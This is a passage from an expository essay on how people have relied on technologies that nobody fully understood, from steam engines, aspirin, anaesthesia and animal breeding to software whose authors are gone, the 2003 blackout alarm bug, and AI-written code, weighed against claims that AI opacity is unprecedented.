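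The other end has more layers, which the visitor does not see. Many websites pass their traffic through a company such as Cloudflare, which filters out attacks and keeps copies of pages close to visitors. Cloudflare (2025) describes the path of a request in its report on a failure of its network. One layer handles HTTP and TLS. A program called the core proxy then applies each customer's security rules, and another program returns a stored copy of the page or fetches it from the customer's own server.

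### Where the division breaks down

TCP cannot deliver anything if the network cable is broken. If the network is overloaded, the data still arrive, but the page loads slowly, and a user who was never supposed to think about packets notices the delay. Spolsky called TCP an abstraction, a simplified picture of something more complicated, and said that an abstraction leaks when the details it hides affect people anyway. His law of leaky abstractions is that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky".

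Most of Spolsky's examples come from programming. Two logically equivalent database queries can differ in speed by a factor of thousands, though the query language exists so that programmers needn't care how the database finds the answer. Software can present files on a distant machine as if they were local, until the connection fails. He concluded that abstractions save programmers time in their work but not in their training, since they still have to learn what lies underneath to repair it.

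*Leaky Abstractions* (2002), a blog post written in reply, calls this framing slightly misleading. It argues that an abstraction is like a specification, which cannot fail. When something goes wrong, either someone implemented the specification incorrectly or the programmer chose the wrong one. The distinction helps engineers decide what to fix, though it makes no difference to a user waiting for a page. Spolsky's slow queries, for instance, return the right results, and nobody had promised they would be fast.

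Cloudflare's failure on 18 November 2025 also began with something that nobody had promised. It passed through several layers:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that its users could see descriptions of some underlying tables that they could already access.
2. Another program regularly asked this database for a list of columns, without specifying which set of tables it wanted. It now received entries for the underlying tables as well, which more than doubled the length of the list.
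3. The program used the list to build a file of "features", the traits by which a machine-learned model judges whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The system sent this file to machines across Cloudflare's network.
4. The core proxy had set aside memory for at most 200 features, well above the 60 or so in normal use. The new file exceeded the limit, and the newer version of the proxy had no way of handling the error, so it crashed.
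5. People trying to reach customers' websites saw an error page.

The database returned accurate information throughout, and the limit on features existed for a good reason. The problem was an old assumption that the list would always include only one set of tables. The engineers who changed the permissions could have understood the database perfectly and still not known that a program elsewhere depended on that assumption.

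The fault was also hard to trace from where it appeared. Cloudflare's system rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first only some parts of the database had received the change, so the network kept failing and recovering. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at about the same time. They also spent time on a storage service that was failing only because it depended on the proxy. The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and by 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file was the trigger. They restored an older version, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. People who understood the separate layers had worked out the cause in about two hours, though a visitor could not have done so from the error page.

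### When distributed understanding works

The telephone network and the web suggest three conditions under which people can reasonably rely on a system that none of them understands whole:

- someone understands every part, or could recover that understanding with reasonable effort;
- the interfaces hold, so that each part behaves as the people who depend on it expect;
- when something goes wrong, others can find the person who knows the part in question.

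Engineers can repair a fault that they did not understand in advance. In October 2025 a fault in the DNS of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, disrupted many online services. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to two copies of an automatic program updating the same address record. One copy confirmed that its instructions were up to date, but then ran so slowly that they were old by the time it applied them. The other copy deleted those instructions as obsolete, which left the record empty. Engineers identified the DNS as the source within 50 minutes and restored the record by 2:25 a.m.

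At that point the system that manages AWS's servers tried to re-establish contact with so many of them at once that its attempts expired before they could finish, and it fell further behind. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Engineers tried several remedies, then slowed the incoming work and restarted selected machines, and by 5:28 the system had reconnected to all the servers. The engineers, who could inspect the system and knew what it was for, had worked out how to recover in about three hours. Recovery can take much longer when the people who wrote a program are gone.

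No engineer can confirm that every interface holds, because people come to rely on behaviour that nobody specified, as people at Cloudflare did. But engineers can limit the damage. After the failure, Cloudflare began work on making its machines check the company's own configuration files as strictly as files from outside, and on adding more switches to turn off a faulty feature everywhere at once.

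Finding the right person depends partly on whether people admit what they don't know. Brendan Gregg, who interviewed engineers at Netflix, used to ask candidates increasingly deep questions about their own specialty until they ran out of answers, to see whether they would admit it or bluff. People readily overrate their understanding of familiar devices, so a colleague who bluffs may sincerely believe the answer and send an investigation in the wrong direction.

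A commenter on Surfing Complexity recalled helping to program a digital telephone switch in 1977. The programmers hoped to isolate a century of older telephone engineering behind a neat set of interfaces, but they failed because the signalling between old pieces of equipment was full of special cases. Knowledge of those cases was hard to find elsewhere, so the team borrowed a veteran engineer named George. Programmers went to his office all day to ask what a particular device would do after a particular series of signals. George thought about it or looked in his binders, and they wrote his answer into the code.

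## Technologies that worked before anyone could explain them

George could answer the programmers' questions because somebody had designed every piece of equipment in his binders. People have also relied on technologies when nobody knew why they worked. These cases bear directly on the stronger reading of premise 1 and on Amodei's statement that developers' ignorance of their own AI systems is essentially unprecedented. The kind of knowledge that was missing varied considerably. An inventor can know every part of a machine without knowing the physics that makes it work, and a chemist can know a drug's exact structure without knowing what it does in the body.

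### Steam engines before thermodynamics

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built an engine to pump water out of a coal mine near Dudley. Steam from a boiler filled a cylinder beneath a piston, while the weight of the pump rods, hanging from the other end of a rocking beam, pulled the piston up. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum. The air outside pushed the piston down, and the beam lifted the pump rods and the water.

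Newcomen understood his steam engine as a mechanic understands a car, because he knew what every part was for. Natural philosophers had already shown that air presses on everything it touches, and Denis Papin had moved a small piston by condensing steam, though historians are unsure how much of this Newcomen had heard. Nobody at the time knew what heat was, or the most work a ton of coal could do.

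James Watt found a major source of wasted heat in the Newcomen steam engine in the 1760s, while he was repairing a model of it for the University of Glasgow. The jet of cold water that condensed the steam also cooled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam had to reheat the metal. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel, which saved a great deal of coal. He found the fault by careful measurement, at a time when no theory connected heat with work.

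In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot gave the first general account of the limits of steam engines. He argued that an engine gets work from heat only by letting it pass from something hot to something cold, and that the most work it can get depends on the two temperatures, not on the machinery. In modern form, the largest fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work is 1 − Tc/Th, where Tc and Th are the cold and hot temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C (373 kelvin) and cooling water at 20 °C (293 kelvin), the limit is about 21%. Newcomen's engines converted around 1% or less. Carnot still thought of heat as a fluid that engines do not use up, an error that physicists corrected only around 1850.

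People used steam engines for well over a century before there was a theory of their efficiency. They could find a leaking valve without the theory. With it, they would also have known how much they could still improve the engines, and that hotter steam would help.

### Bursting boilers

The hotter the steam in a boiler, the higher its pressure. American steamboats used high-pressure engines because they were light and cheap. Boiler explosions on these boats killed about 2,500 people between 1816 and 1848.

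Engineers disagreed about why boilers burst. Some blamed excess pressure. Others thought that red-hot boiler plates split water into its elements and filled the boiler with explosive hydrogen, and a few suspected electricity. In 1830 the federal government began paying the Franklin Institute, a society in Philadelphia that promoted the mechanical arts, to investigate. Its committee built a small boiler with glass windows to test the theories. The committee refuted the hydrogen theory and found that a gradual rise in pressure was enough to burst a boiler. It also measured how iron plate weakens at high temperatures.

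Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, a few months after the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati and killed more than a hundred people. The law required regular boiler inspections but set hardly any standards for them, and the explosions continued. A stricter law in 1852 required inspectors to fill each boiler with cold water once a year and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or splits in this test without exploding. The law also capped the working pressure and required engineers to be licensed. Explosions became less common, though in 1865 the *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people.

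Inspectors could perform the cold-water test without Carnot's theory, and the theory would not have saved the passengers. Engineers knew too little about iron, rivets and the scale that builds up inside boilers, and some tied down safety valves even though they knew it was dangerous. For more than thirty years, passengers boarded with little reason to believe the boiler would hold, except that most boilers did. This counts against premise 2, the claim that relying on poorly understood technology was usually reasonable.

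### Medicines without a mechanism

With drugs, people mostly lacked knowledge of how the patient's body worked. In 1763 Edward Stone, an English clergyman, reported that willow bark had brought down fevers in about 50 people. The remedy worked, but part of his reasoning for it was bad. He argued that willows grow in damp places, where fevers are common, and that cures tend to grow near the diseases they treat.

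*From plant extract to molecular panacea* reports that by 1869 chemists had accurately described the structure of acetylsalicylic acid, a relative of the active substance in the bark. Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at Bayer, prepared a pure sample in August 1897. According to *Novel Applications of NSAIDs*, Bayer's research director Heinrich Dreser then tested it in animals, found that it reduced fever, pain and inflammation, and put it on sale in 1899 as a bitter powder called Aspirin.

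Bayer therefore knew exactly what the substance was and had some evidence of its effects, but nobody knew how it worked. According to the Nobel Prize's page on *John R. Vane*, the British pharmacologist showed in 1971 that aspirin stops the body from forming prostaglandins, hormone-like substances that play a part in pain and fever. A few years later, Philip Majerus and colleagues radioactively labelled the aspirin molecule's acetyl group and found that it attaches to the enzyme that makes prostaglandins.

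How long aspirin went unexplained depends on how complete an explanation one wants. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, puts the explanation in 1995, almost a century after the drug's discovery. *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy* lists at least five biological pathways that aspirin can affect and describes its mechanism as still unclear. Vane's partial answer was still very useful. Prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining, which helps explain why aspirin can make it bleed. According to *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin*, earlier tests had led researchers to regard aspirin as a weak inhibitor of blood clotting, before they learned that it blocks a substance that makes platelets clump together. Many people now take small doses to prevent heart attacks.

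General anaesthesia has gone unexplained for longer. In October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital, who felt little or no pain while a surgeon operated on his neck. Surgeons in Europe took up ether within months. They knew that the vapour made people insensible, that patients usually woke up, and that too much could kill. In London the physician John Snow described the signs that show how deeply a patient is anaesthetised, and built an inhaler that controlled the strength of the vapour.

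Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently noticed that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the less of it a patient needs. Halothane is about 160 times as soluble in oil as nitrous oxide. The dose that keeps half of patients still during an incision is about 0.75% of an atmosphere for halothane and 104% for nitrous oxide, which is about 140 times as much and possible only in a pressure chamber. The rule predicted the strength of many new anaesthetics, and it suggested that these drugs act by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Most researchers now think that they act mainly on proteins in those membranes, so the rule predicted well even though the mechanism it suggested was probably wrong. Nobody can fully explain how acting on these proteins causes a loss of consciousness. In the meantime anaesthetists watch the patient's breathing, pulse and blood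 pressure throughout the operation and adjust the dose.

### Breeding without genetics

In the eighteenth century the English farmer Robert Bakewell bred sheep that fattened unusually fast. He mated animals that had the traits he wanted, often close relatives, and hired out his rams to other farmers, which let him see the lambs they fathered in different flocks. Bakewell did this without knowing how traits were inherited. Charles Darwin, who began *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with the achievements of breeders, conceded that "the laws governing inheritance are quite unknown". Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, but biologists paid little attention to them until 1900.

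Breeders can predict their results fairly well without identifying a single gene. If the animals they choose as parents exceed the flock's average for a trait by S, the offspring will exceed it by about R = h²S. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from inherited differences that parents reliably pass on. Breeders can estimate it from records of related animals. If fleeces average 4 kg across the flock and 5 kg among the chosen parents, and h² is 0.3, the next generation's fleeces should average about 4.3 kg.

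This calculation leaves out other traits that change along with the heavier fleece. In the twentieth century, pig breeders who selected for lean, muscular animals also spread a defect that made some pigs overheat and die under stress. In the 1970s they began testing piglets by having them breathe halothane, which made the susceptible ones go rigid. Breeders could then remove the defect from a herd long before geneticists identified the responsible mutation in 1991. They could correct their mistake without knowing the mechanism, but only after they noticed that pigs were dying.

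### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Historical cases rarely show how much people understood at each step of an improvement. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tried to measure this in a laboratory in Lille, using a wheel with four spokes that rolled down a sloping track about one metre long. Each spoke carried a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 possible wheels. Weights close to the axle let the wheel spin up faster. Weights that put its centre of mass high and forward give it a better start. These effects conflict, because moving a weight outward to raise the centre of mass also makes the wheel harder to spin.

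The participants, mostly students, worked one after another in 14 chains of five people:

1. Each person had five attempts to make the wheel faster.
2. Each then looked at ten pairs of wheels and judged which of the two would be faster, or whether there was no difference.
3. The next person in the chain saw the last two wheels and their speeds, and started from there.

The wheels' average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first people in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth. The best possible wheel would have reached about 154. Scores for understanding barely changed, from 4.60 out of 10 for the first people to 4.47 for the fifth. Random guessing would have scored about 3.3.

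Derex and colleagues ran another 14 chains in which each person also wrote down a theory for the next. The wheels improved at about the same rate, and understanding again barely changed, although the last people in these chains did slightly better on the test. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both effects. Another 15 received a theory about keeping the weights close to the axle, 17 one about the centre of mass, and 18 something irrelevant. People who inherited a theory about one effect understood that effect better, and the other worse, than people who inherited no theory. They mostly built wheels that fitted their theory, so they seldom saw how other wheels performed.

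François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test was flawed. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak recalls noticing that "no difference" was never the right answer. Participants who assumed that the three answers were about equally common would have chosen it about a third of the time, and been wrong each time. The Lyon group rebuilt the wheel, wrote longer tests without this option, and added a control group who never used the wheel. In their results, published in 2021, understanding rose along with speed. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, a later experiment by the same group, reports the same result when participants received only partial or degraded information. The objection is fair but does not fully explain the difference, because a misleading option would lower every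 generation's scores and would not by itself hide an improvement from one generation to the next.

A third group repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) found that scores on the test of paired wheels rose only slightly and were unrelated to the speed of the wheels people built. But people's written theories improved over the first four generations, and those who wrote better theories tended to build faster wheels. The researchers conclude that the test was flawed, because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. The improving theories do not clearly show understanding either, since each person had just read the previous person's theory and could repeat it. Högberg and colleagues also point out that participants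 moved the weights through a computer and never touched the wheel, and that some were surprised to learn there was a real one in the room.

The three experiments do not settle whether understanding usually grows as a technology improves. None of them shows that people must fully understand a device before they can improve it, and the Lille result suggests that they can improve it greatly without understanding it any better.

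Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied how well Hadza bow makers understand their bows. The Hadza are hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Almost all Hadza men own a bow, and they start making their own as small children. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), the team interviewed 64 skilled bow makers aged 15 to 77 in five camps. Some questions asked whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow were harder to draw, or if the string sat further from the wood. The bow makers understood some of these trade-offs but not others. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and the researchers found no group of experts who understood the rest. Some features of the bows seem to follow custom rather than beliefs about performance.

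The evidence from the Hadza supports premise 1 better than the studies of zippers and bicycles do, because these men make their bows as well as use them. It also complicates Weber's belief that people in simpler societies knew their tools incomparably better than a passenger knows a streetcar. The Hadza bow makers surely know far more about their bows than most passengers know about electric motors, but their knowledge has gaps that nobody in the community can fill.

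*Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* suggests why such gaps in understanding need not matter much. Technologies use natural phenomena that have reliable effects. A bow, for example, uses the elasticity of wood. Bent wood springs back the same way from year to year, whatever the bow maker believes about it.

### Accuracy without explanation

Writing about machine learning in 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used the history of medicine to argue that doctors often cannot meet the common expectation that experts should be able to explain their recommendations. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge needs a certain beam because they know the relevant causes almost completely, but doctors often lack such knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone found its mechanism, and they still cannot say for certain why lithium steadies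 people's moods. London cites Aristotle's observation that people with experience and no theory often get better results than people who know only the theory.

London also thinks that plausible explanations have hurt patients. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers also expected large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped their trial early because people taking the supplements had higher rates of cancer and death than those who were not.

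London concludes that where people know little about causes, they should judge a model by its accuracy on its intended task. He argues that regulators should restrict each model to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models, even when they are less accurate, "a lethal prejudice" because it means missing diagnoses that a better model would have caught.

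Critics often cite a neural network that estimated patients' risk of dying from pneumonia. It rated people with asthma as lower-risk than other patients. In the hospital records they did die less often, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the ratings to decide whom to send home, some asthmatic patients could have died. London replies that the network accurately predicted which patients die under current treatment, and that the error would lie in using it to predict which patients would die without that treatment. He is right about the error, but someone has to realise that the two predictions differ. Researchers first noticed the problem in a simpler model whose rules they could read, and the network's accuracy score, however high, would not have revealed it.

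### Intellectual debt

Zittrain draws on much the same medical history but is more worried. He notes that the leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, states that nobody knows how it works. Drug companies often find such drugs by trying many substances, and machine learning now produces unexplained answers in other fields. He calls this "intellectual debt", because people benefit from an answer now and put off explaining it, sometimes forever. He accepts some of this debt, and thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown.

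Zittrain's first worry is that people who have no theory of how a system works cannot predict how it will behave in unusual conditions. Students at MIT changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, and Google's image recogniser labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. People could not have predicted this error from the system's good record on ordinary photographs. Zittrain compares people who trust such a record to a chicken that expects the farmer to keep feeding it every day.

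He also worries about systems that use one another's outputs as inputs. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that two booksellers on Amazon were asking $1.7 million and $2.1 million for an ordinary book about flies. Each day the first seller set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and the second set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Both prices therefore rose by a factor of 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.268, each day. At that rate, a price of $50 would pass $1.7 million in about six weeks.

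As Zittrain says, no learned model was involved, and both pricing rules were simple enough for Eisen to work out from a few days of prices. So the example shows that systems can interact badly even when each one is easy to explain. Opacity makes such problems harder to foresee and trace, but does not create them. Drugs are a better example of intellectual debt that compounds. Ten drugs can form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, and without knowing the mechanisms, researchers have few ways of telling which are dangerous. Zittrain says doctors discover many interactions only after the drugs are on sale.

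This is also where Zittrain challenges London's proposal most strongly. If developers test a model on one kind of input, and that input later comes from another model that changes every few months, the old test no longer covers how people use the model. London recommends continuing to check a model after it goes into use. But a hospital can only repeat the check if it knows that the input has changed, and Zittrain expects people to build models into larger systems and forget about them, as builders did with asbestos.

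Zittrain also worries about who will do the explaining. Companies hold much of the data behind machine learning and may be content with answers that work, while academics who want to find the theory behind those answers can't see the systems. He proposes keeping a public "balance sheet" of the places where people rely on unexplained answers, and storing copies of widely used datasets and algorithms where researchers can examine them. He thinks this is worth doing for a model that makes health predictions, but not for one that invents pizza toppings. American steamboats had no such arrangements in the 1820s, and people learned how dangerous the boats were mainly from explosions.

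### The nearest precedents

Breeding resembles machine learning more than the other cases do. Breeders set a goal and kept the animals that brought them closer to it, and training a model is also a kind of selection by results. Breeders could not explain how the animals' bodies produced the traits they wanted, and they sometimes got traits they had not intended, as the pig farmers did. Amodei makes a similar comparison when he describes AI using a gardener's trellis.

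But Bakewell started with sheep that were already useful. Farmers had kept sheep for thousands of years and had a good idea of what even an unusual one might do. Developers usually start a new network from random numbers and have much less experience of what the result may do. However, they have an advantage over Bakewell because they can copy a model, stop it at any point and read every number in it.

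Aspirin resembles a learned model in a different way, because patients relied on it for decades on the evidence of results alone. London's argument depends on this likeness. But chemists could check that each tablet contained the same small molecule, and doctors gave it for a short list of complaints. Nobody can explain the learned model itself, and people may use a single language model for thousands of unrelated tasks. Patients under anaesthesia also have a specialist who stays with them, which few chatbot users have. Aspirin and anaesthetics, like the Hadza bow, depend on natural effects that change little from year to year. A learned model depends on patterns in its data, which can disappear when people change what they do. For example, the link between asthma and survival would disappear if hospitals stopped sending asthmatic patients to intensive care.

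The steam engine is the least similar of these technologies to opaque machine learning, though people often bring it up first. Newcomen could say what each part of his engine did but didn't know the general physics behind it. The developers of a language model know exactly what arithmetic it performs but cannot say what most of its parts contribute to a particular answer.

These cases show that Amodei is wrong if "unprecedented" means that people had never before relied on something its makers could not explain. Breeders, bow makers and the first sellers of aspirin were all unable, to some degree, to explain what they produced. He could reply that a sheep is not an engineered product, and that Bayer's chemists understood the tablet even if they did not understand how it worked in the body. His claim holds on that narrower reading, because none of these cases involves a device that people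 built from scratch but whose working parts they could not distinguish by function.

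## Software whose makers no longer understand it

Some large computer programs have ended up with nobody who can explain how they work, even though programmers wrote every line and usually knew what their own lines were for. The problem starts when other people change the program and the original programmers leave. Computer scientists were describing this by the 1970s, long before anyone relied on large learned models.

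### Programs without authors

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist known for the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, devoted a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to incomprehensible programs. He wrote that teams built large systems over many years, and that most of the original programmers had left by the time the systems were in use. Other programmers then patched the systems whenever they malfunctioned, and eventually no single person or small team could understand how they worked.

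Weizenbaum contrasted these systems with the few programs that were based on a good theory of their subject, such as one that did algebra and one that identified molecules from chemical measurements. Someone who knows the theory can work out what the program should do in a new case, and so can recognise a wrong answer. There may be no such standard for a program built up from patches. He thought these systems could only grow, because nobody would dare to remove anything without understanding the whole.

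In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, Rosenberg wrote that some systems had evolved into their present form and "cannot be said to have authors". Rosenberg also argued that incomprehensibility is not a property of a system in the way that colour is a property of an orange. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day and incomprehensible to the analysts who try to modify it. This anticipates Humphreys, who defined opacity as relative to a particular person.

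Rosenberg doubted that tidier programming would solve this, because people may find better-structured code easier to follow and still be unable to say how the program relates to the problem they believe it is solving. Neither Weizenbaum nor Rosenberg measured how many systems were in this state. Rosenberg reported that the head of engineering at Burroughs, a large computer maker, considered such systems the industry's most serious problem, but gave the source as "hearsay".

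### What leaves with the programmers

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur explained why written records do not prevent this loss. He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. Following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, he called this understanding a theory. People who have a theory in this sense can do something well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

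One of his examples concerned a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer, and group A gave them the full code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice. Even so, several of group B's main proposals ignored features that the documents discussed at length, and would have added patches that ruined the design. Group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that used the existing design. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but miscellaneous additions had made it useless.

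Naur's second example was a program of about 200,000 lines that monitored factory production. The maker's programmers who diagnosed faults had worked on it since the design stage. They relied on their memory and the annotated code, and could not think of any other document that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly ran into difficulties that the maker's programmers easily cleared up.

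According to Naur, someone who has a program's theory can say which part of the world each piece of code deals with, why the code is as it is, and how best to change the program to meet a new demand. That last ability depends on seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does. He thought people could not reduce this sense of similarity to rules, just as they could not write rules for recognising a face or the taste of a wine.

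In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. Computers may go on running it and producing useful results, and people notice the death only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He called reviving the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", but added that this would rarely be needed, since new programmers usually have some contact with the old ones. He expected even a partial revival to be costly and to produce a theory that might not match the code. He preferred to discard the code and let the new team solve the problem afresh.

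Naur's evidence is a few cases that he or people he knew had experienced, and group B may just have been weaker programmers. If he is right, though, people can often recover what code does by reading and running it, but not any unrecorded reasons behind it. An engineer who studies an abandoned anti-skid program can find out that it waits a fraction of a second before releasing the brake, but may never find out whether the designers chose that delay to suit the valves or the tyres, or to stop an early version from rattling.

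### Accidents that nobody can follow in time

A system can also become briefly opaque to people who usually understand it well enough. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve was closed because they misread a light in the control room, which showed only that the valve had received its signal to close.

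Perrow named two properties that make such accidents likely. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see or quickly understand. It has tight coupling if one event leads rapidly to the next, with little slack for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely causes another to fail. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow argued that such systems will occasionally have serious accidents however careful people are. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

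Perrow saw no easy way for managers to prevent these accidents. People on the spot need freedom to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but tight coupling requires them to follow a prepared procedure immediately, and an organisation cannot easily demand both. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control replied that well-trained organisations run such systems for years with few serious accidents. Their examples suggest that Perrow was too pessimistic about prevention, though they do not refute his account of why operators are baffled when an accident occurs.

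### The alarm program in the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a power failure cut off about 50 million people in eight American states and Canada. Part of the cause was a fault in a computer program at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. Its control room used XA/21, a system made by GE Energy, which sounded alarms when a power line or another important piece of equipment changed state. That afternoon events unfolded as follows:

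1. Shortly after 14:14 the alarm program stalled. The operators received no more alarms, and nothing warned them that the alarm program itself had stopped.
2. Unprocessed events piled up until the main server failed at 14:41. The backup server took over the program in its stalled state, and failed 13 minutes later.
3. FirstEnergy's computer staff, alerted by automatic messages, restarted the main server by 15:08. Its checks looked normal, so they thought they had fixed it. The alarm program was still frozen, but they did not check with the control room.
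4. Between 15:05 and 15:41 three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut off. Neighbouring organisations telephoned with warnings, but the operators trusted their out-of-date screens and discounted the calls.
5. At 15:42 an operator told the computer staff that the alarms were not working. They discussed a complete restart and decided against it, because the grid was already in a precarious state and they would have had even less information while the computers were down.

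Both of Perrow's properties were present here. The backup server, a safety device, failed because it copied the fault it was supposed to protect against. When one line shuts off, its electricity immediately shifts onto the remaining lines, so the operators had little time to work out what was happening.

Afterwards nobody knew why the program had stalled. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), about half a dozen people at GE Energy worked with FirstEnergy and outside consultants to find the cause. They did not immediately rule out Blaster, a malicious program that was spreading across the internet the week of the blackout. They went through roughly a million lines of alarm code in a system of four million lines. About eight weeks after the blackout, they found a race condition, an error that occurs only when two processes act at nearly the same moment.

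A coding error in XA/21 let two processes write to the same data at once. Programmers normally prevent this by letting only one process write at a time. Without that rule, two processes can act like two clerks who share a ledger and both find the same empty line before either writes on it. Both then write on that line, and the entry becomes unreadable. In XA/21, the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

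The two processes had to collide within a few milliseconds, so the engineers could not simply run the program and watch it fail. They reproduced the crash in a Florida laboratory by feeding the program alarms and inserting delays into the code, which lengthened the time in which a collision could happen. GE told The Register that its customers had run the system for more than three million hours, or about 340 years on a single installation, without triggering the fault. CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* dates the diagnosis slightly later, by late October, and says the repair was ready on 19 November. GE sent it to more than 100 other customers the next day.

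For about two months, nobody understood an important part of how XA/21 behaved, but engineers eventually worked it out. Their search doesn't refute Naur, because the program was not dead in his sense. GE still maintained it, and had the code, a laboratory to run it in and customers who could supply records. The engineers also had to explain only one fault, which is a much smaller job than recovering the reasons behind four million lines of code.

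The bug explained why the control room had no alarms, but not the whole blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the electricity industry's reliability council, traced the causes to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, rather than to events like "the alarm processor failed". Software engineers could not have learned from the code why FirstEnergy let the trees grow, or why its computer staff and operators did not talk to each other.

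### Whether anyone in the chain understands

Until recently, a programmer had thought through each piece of even the most neglected program. This may no longer be true of code that AI writes. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding". *SkillCenter* (2026) describes it as a way of working in which a developer says in ordinary language what the program should do, a language model writes it, and the developer accepts or rejects the result based on whether it seems to work. Tools that generated code had existed for years, but developers' willingness to stop reading the code was new.

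In February 2026 Surfing Complexity brought together three people's posts on the subject:

- Simon Wardley, who studies business strategy and technology, warned that it is dangerous to build things without understanding the mechanism underneath.
- Adam Jacob, a co-founder of the software company Chef, held that AI is changing how ordinary software development gets done and has proved too useful to go away.
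- Bruce Perens, who wrote the Open Source Definition, pointed out that what Wardley fears has in a sense already happened. Many developers have no idea how modern processors and operating systems really work, and the mental models they do have are wrong in fundamental ways.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes the blog, thought all of them were right and added that the benefits of AI exceed its risks. A reader asked how he could know that, given that the post was about how little anyone knows.

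Wardley clarified his worry in a reply in the comments. It has never been a problem, he wrote, that one person does not understand the entire chain. An executive who never looks at code relies on a technical director who can read it, managers who used to write it and senior developers who check the work of junior ones. The executive delegates attention, but "comprehension still remains in the chain", or is at least recoverable in principle. Developers have always delegated too, to code libraries and compilers. With AI, he argued, they also delegate comprehension, to systems that can offer only plausible-sounding explanations of code after producing it.

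This answers Perens fairly well. A developer may misunderstand a processor, but its designers understand it better, and its manual documents what each instruction does. Similarly, few people read the machine instructions that a compiler produces, but the people who wrote the compiler know its translation rules and can correct them. But when a language model writes a program from a vague request, nobody has stated a rule that connects the request to the code, so the person who made the request has to check the code or use it unchecked.

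Wardley's picture of the past is somewhat flattering, though. Weizenbaum and Naur had described chains with missing links decades earlier, and Wardley himself concedes that many organisations find it hard to regain an understanding of their old systems. Another commenter thought that someone who lets AI write a program and looks only at the result is much like the user of any other product, and saw nothing wrong with this if the result was good enough. But the commenter admitted that such a person might struggle to develop the program further, as Naur had predicted for programs whose team has gone.

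### How much AI-written code people review

AI companies report that AI writes a large share of their own code. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic stated that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its programs in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated over a quarter of the company's new code. Both companies sell AI tools and produced these figures themselves, and the figures do not measure how closely anyone read the code.

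*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the internal records of a software company that sells AI products but has no say in the analysis. It covers 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before merging, made by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technical director asked the engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. The company reached this target in the tenth month.

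| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
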